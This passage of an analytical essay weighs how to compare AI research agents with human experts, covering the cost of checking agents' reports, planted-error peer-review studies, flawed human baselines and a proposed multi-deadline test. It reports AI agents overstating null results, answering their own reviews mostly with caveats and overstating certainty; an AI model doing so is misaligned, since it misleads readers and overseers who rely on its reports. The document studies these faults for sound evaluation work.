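The agents' papers also scored higher for clarity and for the detail another researcher would need to repeat the work.

The judges' scores in the study are hard to trust because the judges seem to have barely noticed a large difference in novelty. Human papers introduced something new more than four times as often, but the novelty scores differ by less than half a point.

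The high score for rigour is also doubtful. The researchers found that when reviewers relied on the text alone, agents often overstated null results (experiments that found no effect) and overlooked errors in the code. One laboratory founded a journal in which AI reviewers reran the code on the original data, which caught flaws that reading had missed. The ratings for novelty and significance came from text alone. If the ratings for rigour did too, an experiment with a serious bug could easily have scored nine out of ten.

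Agents in the project corrected themselves publicly, and some of them withdrew claims before publication. The researchers still concluded that interaction between agents wasn't enough to ensure rigour, and that people had to decide which results deserved attention.

Human experts were much harsher in a smaller study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The people who wrote those papers then reviewed the results on a scale from 1 to 6 and rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1. One reviewer found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important".

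The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own approach, so they may have been too strict. Two papers are also too few to give a reliable failure rate. But the failures are relevant to supervision. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents' automatic reviews of their own work had raised many of the same faults, and that the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs to understand what had gone wrong. An ordinary user would spend far less, but the figure gives an idea of how long it can take to reconstruct what an agent did in six days.

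### The cost of checking a report

For a research report, the total time is the time to produce it plus the time to check and repair it:

$$T = P + nc + er$$

Here $P$ is the production time, $n$ the number of claims somebody checks, $c$ the time per check, $e$ the number of errors they find and $r$ the time to repair each one.

The doctors who labelled facts for SciConBench took about six minutes per fact. At that rate, checking 300 claims takes 30 hours. The table also uses invented but plausible figures: the agent writes the report in ten minutes, 5% of the claims are wrong, each error takes 20 minutes to repair, and 40 of the claims are decisive, meaning the reader's decision depends on them. It assumes that errors are spread evenly and that the checker catches every error in the claims they check.

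| | Claims checked | Checking | Repairs | Total time | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 minutes | 15 |
| Decisive claims only | 40 | 4 hours | 40 minutes | 4 hours 50 minutes | 13 |
| Every claim | 300 | 30 hours | 5 hours | 35 hours 10 minutes | 0 |

With a full check, the agent's ten minutes make up less than 0.5% of the total time, and an agent ten times as fast would save only nine minutes. A fully checked report still saves time for someone who would otherwise need two working weeks to write it, but not for someone who would need 30 hours. People's reports contain errors too, but writers have already read their sources, so checking their own drafts should take less time per claim.

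Six minutes per claim may be too low. SciConBench's doctors compared each fact with a short text they had in front of them, but a reader of an agent's report may have to open a long paper and find the right passage. Bad citations also add time. If 11% of the 300 claims cite a page that doesn't support them, as in the larger audit of AI Overviews, and each of those takes 20 minutes to resolve, checking takes nearly 38 hours instead of 30.

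Checking only the decisive claims cuts the total by 86%, but the reader has to decide which claims those are. A claim is worth checking when the expected loss from leaving it alone is greater than the cost of the check:

$$p(L - r) > c$$

In this formula, $p$ is the chance that the claim is wrong and $L$ is the time lost if the error stays in the report. At a 5% error rate and six minutes per check, a claim is worth checking if leaving an error in it would waste at least two hours more than repairing it would take. Interpretations deserve more suspicion, because when scientists checked reports by Kosmos in 2025, they rejected about 42% of the statements that combined data analysis with literature. At that rate the threshold falls to 14 minutes, so nearly any interpretation that matters is worth checking.

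This also means that the middle row of the table may be too optimistic, because decisive claims are often interpretations. If 40 of them were as unreliable as Kosmos's interpretations, about 17 would be wrong, and the total time would rise to nearly ten hours.

In the table's example, 13 errors remain among the 260 unchecked claims. They do no harm if the reader judged correctly which claims mattered and nobody reuses the report for another purpose. A doctor who asks whether zinc shortens colds may treat the doses as background and leave them unchecked, but a colleague might then use the report to choose a dose. Checking a random sample of the 260 claims helps to show how many errors are left, but a sample of 30 takes three hours to check, and about one such sample in five would include none of the 13 errors.

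Checkers also miss errors in the claims they do examine. The specialists in the DeepFact study caught 53% to 73% of the planted errors when working alone. At those rates, 30 hours of checking would leave four to seven of the 15 errors in the report. If two of the 40 decisive claims were wrong, a checker would have a 47% to 72% chance of missing at least one. A second AI system could pick out doubtful claims for a person to check, much as in DeepFact's audits, but it would miss any mistake it shared with the first.

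None of these sums covers omissions. The checker can notice a missing caveat by reading each source's conclusion as well as the number the report cites. A trial the agent never found is harder to notice, because no claim in the report leads to it. The checker would have to run a second search, which is one of the slow stages the agent was meant to spare them.

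## How to design a fair comparison with people

People miss many errors when they check a report, and AI might do the checking better. In a study from October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 language models reports of clinical trials that contained planted errors of method. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors and human reviewers had found 27%, according to Geekweek, a Polish technology site. This isn't a fair comparison, because the human figure comes from a 2008 experiment in which the reviewers were doing a different job.

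### 96% against 27%

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, enrolled 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and sent them three papers. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors. On average the reviewers found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major ones, or 29% to 33%. (The 27% in Rust's study probably includes the minor errors.)

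The reviewers didn't know about the planted errors, and nobody had asked them to list every fault. An editor mainly needs to know whether to publish a paper, and one fatal flaw can settle that. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly took part in another *BMJ* experiment, with eight planted errors, and later described it in a letter. Greenhalgh had named three fatal flaws, judged the paper beyond repair and offered a fuller list, which the editors never requested. The experimenters could have credited Greenhalgh with at most three of the eight errors. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out about the new study that a language model continues checking for errors after finding a fatal flaw.

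But stopping early can't be the whole explanation. Schroter and colleagues report that reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did, although they had less reason to stop. Many evidently just missed that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way. Fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper noticed this, compared with more than 60% of those who rejected it.

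The reviewers and the models each had other advantages. The reviewers spent nearly two hours on each paper, according to the figures in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, while the models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes. But the models had learned guidelines for clinical trials that were not yet in general use in 2008.

The large human sample gives a precise measurement of how many errors reviewers reported in 2008 under ordinary instructions, but it doesn't show how many they could have found if they had tried to find them all. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first one. The 95% confidence interval for the average for that paper therefore runs only from about 2.4 to 2.8 errors.

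Because the models might have memorised the old papers, Rust's team repeated the test on 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended, and gave the models no internet access. The best score rose to 99%. Гоменюк (2026) adds, in the Russian news report *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, that these papers contained the same 14 types of error, and that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the reviews blind against a fixed answer key. This is good evidence that current models can find errors of those types, but the human score still comes from 2008.

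How many errors a model catches seems to depend heavily on the type of error. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one field-specific flaw in each of 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. Four current models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) used 91 real errors that had led to corrections or retractions, and no model tested found more than about 21% of them. Those models are now old, but real errors may also be harder to find than planted ones.

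A model that reports everything will find every error, so a fair test has to count false alarms too. The models in Rust's study reported faults in 14% to 29% of cases where nobody had altered the paper. Suppose these are rates per paper, and one paper in 20 has a serious flaw. Out of 1,000 papers, a model that catches 96% of the flawed ones would flag 48 of those 50, along with 133 to 276 of the other 950. Only 15% to 27% of its warnings would be right. Some of the "false" alarms may be real errors, since good journals publish flawed papers.

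*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes what happened when nobody separated an AI's valid warnings from its false ones. A widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. An astrophysicist looked at a few and judged that the first was at most a generous description of results that the evidence did support. A few cases can't give an error rate for all 872, but Durrett complains that experts ended up spending their time correcting the AI.

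In a fairer version of the planted-error study, today's reviewers would get the same 58 papers, mixed with unaltered ones. People and models would both be told to list every error, and would lose marks for false alarms.

### What readers need to know about the people

Unfair human baselines have a long history. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examined tests of natural language understanding (NLU) on which software had apparently overtaken people. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten such tasks, the best systems beat the human score on six. But the systems answered every question, while on one task people answered only 3% of them. People were paid between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour, and for some tasks their pay was not reported. The answer keys also contained mistakes. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly good substitute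 for shampoo, but the key gave "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it.

Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence either that language models were superhuman or that people were still better. Those models are long obsolete, but newer comparisons with people still have the same faults. WideSearch's human score, for example, comes from ten people who did two tasks each.

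Testers now have a checklist they could borrow. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what AI companies should publish when they test models for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. Their section on human baselines, which draws on separate guidance by Wei and colleagues, would suit a test of research reports just as well. They illustrate it with an invented test:

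| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Number and qualifications | 15 experts with PhDs in relevant sciences and 4 to 28 years of experience |
| Recruitment | An existing network, referrals and direct approaches; 13 of the 15 from the US |
| Time | Up to 8 hours, with an average of 7.5 minutes per question |
| Tools | The internet and basic modelling software, but no AI |
| Pay | $200 an hour, plus up to $200 for a high score |
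| Differences from the AI's test | A survey form with text boxes |
| Result | 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3% |

People who are badly paid or short of time will score below their ability, just as a model will with poor instructions. Wei and colleagues warn that testers sometimes give people a shortened version of the test to save money, which makes the human and AI scores harder to compare. For the AI, McCaslin and colleagues ask for the exact model, its tools and limits, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the score.

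STREAM covers only how testers report a test, so a bad comparison could still meet every requirement, though readers would be able to see what was wrong with it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found noticeable gaps.

### A test with four competitors and three deadlines

The test proposed here would compare a single expert, a team of three experts, an expert using AI, and AI working alone. Each would answer the same questions with deadlines of 1, 8 and 40 hours.

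The test questions could come from systematic reviews that are finished but not yet published. Each question would then have a careful answer that AI systems could not have learned in training or found online. Testers would choose questions that depend on studies newer than the models' training data, and block older reviews that give the answer away, as in SciConBench's clean room. They would block the same reviews for the human participants.

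Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a score means little unless we know how difficult the questions were, and that tests are meant to predict how a system will do in use. So the testers should sort the questions by difficulty beforehand, for example by the number of trials and how much they conflict, and report results for each group. If a system beat people on medical questions, that would predict little about how well it would do on company valuations.

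All the experts would have led at least two published systematic reviews in a neighbouring field. Testers would assign questions at random, and nobody would get the same question twice. Those using AI would practise with the agent first. The others would work on monitored computers, because FutureHouse found that asking people not to use AI wasn't enough when it had no way to enforce the rule.

The human participants' bonus should reward important findings and shrink with every serious error. The biologists in FutureHouse's study of PaperQA2 faced no penalty for guessing, which made their precision hard to compare with the system's. The AI agent's instructions would describe the same scoring rule.

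**Time and money.** The deadlines measure elapsed time, so a team of three gets 120 hours of labour in a 40-hour week. The agent may search and check until the deadline, and may spend as much on computing as one expert costs. At $100 an hour, that is $4,000 for the longest job. Without these allowances, testers might compare a week of expert work with a ten-minute run and learn little about what the agent could do in a week.

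Every competitor submits a report with a conclusion of at most 1,500 words, a table of the studies used, the passage that supports each claim, and a probability for each main conclusion. The word limit stops a competitor from winning through length alone. An editor then puts all the reports into one format without changing the claims.

Two auditors check each report's claims against their sources without knowing who wrote the report, and a third settles disagreements. The testers hide some known errors among the claims to measure how many the auditors miss, as in the DeepFact study. The auditors also guess who wrote each report. If they are usually right, the audit wasn't really blind, and the testers should say so.

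The unpublished review can't be the only answer key, since the reviewers may have missed trials too. If a competitor reports an important finding that the review lacks, and the auditors confirm it, it goes on the list for everyone. An agent would then get credit for finding a zinc trial that the reviewers missed.

### Four results to keep apart

Combining everything into one score would let the choice of weights decide the winner, so the testers should report four results separately.

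*Coverage of important findings* is recall, limited to findings that could affect the conclusion. Specialists who take no other part in the test would decide which findings qualify. For example, a synthesis would be marked down for missing a large trial but not for leaving out the colour of its tablets.

*Serious errors* are mistakes that could change a reader's decision, such as a reversed effect, an invented trial or weak evidence described as strong. The testers should give both the average number of serious errors per report and the share of reports with none.

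*Calibration* is how well the stated probabilities match the results. One common measure is the Brier score, where 0 is perfect:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to conclusion $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the conclusion is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a report gives ten conclusions a probability of 90% and seven are right, it scores 0.25, no better than if it had given every conclusion 50%. Giving them all 70% would earn a better score of 0.21. Penalising overconfidence matters particularly for AI, because overstating certainty is one of its most persistent faults.

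*Time to a report fit for use* includes the hours spent checking and repairing a draft, which can far exceed the time the agent took to write it. The testers must define "fit for use" in advance, for example as 80% coverage with no serious errors. They should count any report that never reaches that standard as a failure instead of leaving it out of the average.

### How the deadline can decide the winner

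On a graph of coverage against hours, the agent's line would rise steeply within minutes and then go nearly flat, because further searches mostly return what it already has. The expert's line would rise slowly at first, while the expert is still choosing search terms, but would keep rising for days and eventually cross the agent's.

A simple formula produces curves of this kind:

$$C(t) = C_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

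$C_{\max}$ is the highest coverage a competitor can reach, $t$ is the time in hours, and $\tau$ is how long it takes to get about 63% of the way to that ceiling. In this invented example, the agent has a ceiling of 70% and a $\tau$ of 15 minutes, the expert 90% and 8 hours, and the team 95% and 4 hours. The expert with AI starts from the agent's 70% and approaches 92% at the expert's pace.

| | 1 hour | 8 hours | 40 hours | Time to reach 80% |
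|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 69% | 70% | 70% | Never |
| One expert | 11% | 57% | 89% | 17.6 hours |
| Team of three | 21% | 82% | 95% | 7.4 hours |
| Expert with AI | 73% | 84% | 92% | 4.8 hours |

The agent beats the single expert by 58 points after one hour and by 13 after eight. Their scores are equal at about 12 hours, and after 40 the agent is 19 points behind. Someone who tested only one deadline could therefore call the agent superhuman or far from it, depending on whether they chose one hour or 40. The team is already ahead of the agent by the eighth hour.

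Making the agent ten times as fast would add one point in the first column and nothing in the later ones. To tie with the expert at 40 hours, the agent would need a ceiling of 90%. Opening the supplementary files it now ignores might raise its ceiling.

Real curves might look quite different. An agent may keep improving for days if it uses the time to check its own work, and an expert may get tired or run out of ideas. The test therefore needs at least three deadlines. OpenScholar's experts took about an hour per question, so that study's results apply only to the first column.

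### When "no significant difference" means too little data

Suppose the testers compare the agent with single experts on 50 questions at the 40-hour deadline, and call a report sound if it has no serious errors.

| | Expert's report sound | Expert's report not sound |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's report sound** | 34 | 5 |
| **AI's report not sound** | 7 | 4 |

The agent wrote 39 sound reports (78%) and the experts 41 (82%), so the agent is four points behind. With $n$ questions, a difference of $\delta$, and a share $d$ of questions on which only one side's report was sound, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

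$$\delta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

Here $\delta$ is −0.04, $d$ is 12/50 and $n$ is 50, which gives an interval from −17.5 to +9.5 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant. This doesn't show that the agent is as good as the experts, because the data are also compatible with the agent writing 17 fewer sound reports in every hundred. A smaller study would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so treating a non-significant result as proof of equality gives researchers an incentive to collect less data.

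A non-inferiority test deals with this by asking whether the agent is worse by more than a stated amount. Before the test, the testers choose the largest loss that users would accept in return for a faster or cheaper report, called the margin. The agent passes only if the whole interval lies above that loss. Here is how to read some possible results with a margin of 10 points:

| Interval for AI minus expert, in points | Conclusion |
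|---|---|
| +3 to +21 | The AI is better |
| −6 to +8 | The AI is not worse by more than the margin |
| −8 to −1 | The AI is worse, but by less than the margin |
| −25 to −12 | The AI is worse by more than the margin |
| −17.5 to +9.5 | Undecided |

Someone who wants a list of leads might accept a margin of 10 points, but a panel writing a treatment guideline might not accept even two. Almost any agent would pass with a large enough margin, so the testers have to publish the margin and their reasons for choosing it before they see the results.

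If the agent and the experts are really equal, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{m^2}$$

where $m$ is the margin. With $d$ at 0.24 and a 10-point margin, that is about 190 questions. A 5-point margin needs about 750. Large differences are much cheaper to detect. If the agent's true lead at one hour were 30 points, about 40 questions would give an 80% chance of a significant result, even if the two sides' outcomes differed on half the questions.

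At $100 an hour, paying one expert per question would cost $152,000 for 190 questions at eight hours each, and $760,000 at 40 hours each. The complete test, with five people working on each question at all three deadlines, would take about 46,500 hours and cost nearly $4.7 million, excluding auditors' pay. A sensible tester would start with one expert per question at eight hours, which would take 1,520 hours in total, about a third of the time the LifeSearch team spent building a test with no human scores.

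Those figures treat every question as separate evidence, which is only fair if enough different people take part. In King and Worthington's study, three editors judged only ten pairs of reviews and preferred the AI's 87% of the time. If their 30 judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 70% to 95%. But three verdicts on the same pair are likely to agree. If the second and third verdicts add no information, the study has only ten observations and the interval widens to 56% to 97%. Similarly, if five experts answer 38 questions each, the results mostly describe those five experts.

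The number of comparisons also needs a limit. Three human groups, three deadlines and four results make 36 comparisons with the agent. Even if there were no real differences, about two would be statistically significant by chance, and one of those would probably favour the agent. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance. Here, the testers would name one main comparison before starting and treat the other 35 as supporting evidence.

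### Which people the word would refer to

Suppose the main comparison is with single experienced reviewers who each have eight hours. The agent should count as superhuman on that comparison only if the whole confidence interval for the difference in coverage (agent minus reviewer) lies above zero, and if the agent passes non-inferiority tests, with strict margins, for serious errors and calibration. If it covered more but made many more serious errors, the accurate description would be "broader than a single reviewer in eight hours".

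A win over the team of three at 40 hours would be far more impressive, and closer to what most people mean by superhuman synthesis. It still wouldn't show that the agent could beat a Cochrane team with a year. If the expert with AI beats the agent working alone, human judgment still adds something, even if the agent beats every unaided expert. If the pair does no better than the agent, the expert's time is hard to justify on quality alone.

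All of these comparisons use averages, but Morris and colleagues reserve "superhuman" for systems that do better than everyone, which no sample can prove. If the agent beat all 40 reviewers in a random sample, up to 7% of all such reviewers could still be better than it, at 95% confidence. To show that it had reached the 99th percentile, Level 4 on their scale, it would have to beat about 300 reviewers without a loss, even assuming that each reviewer's score measures ability exactly.
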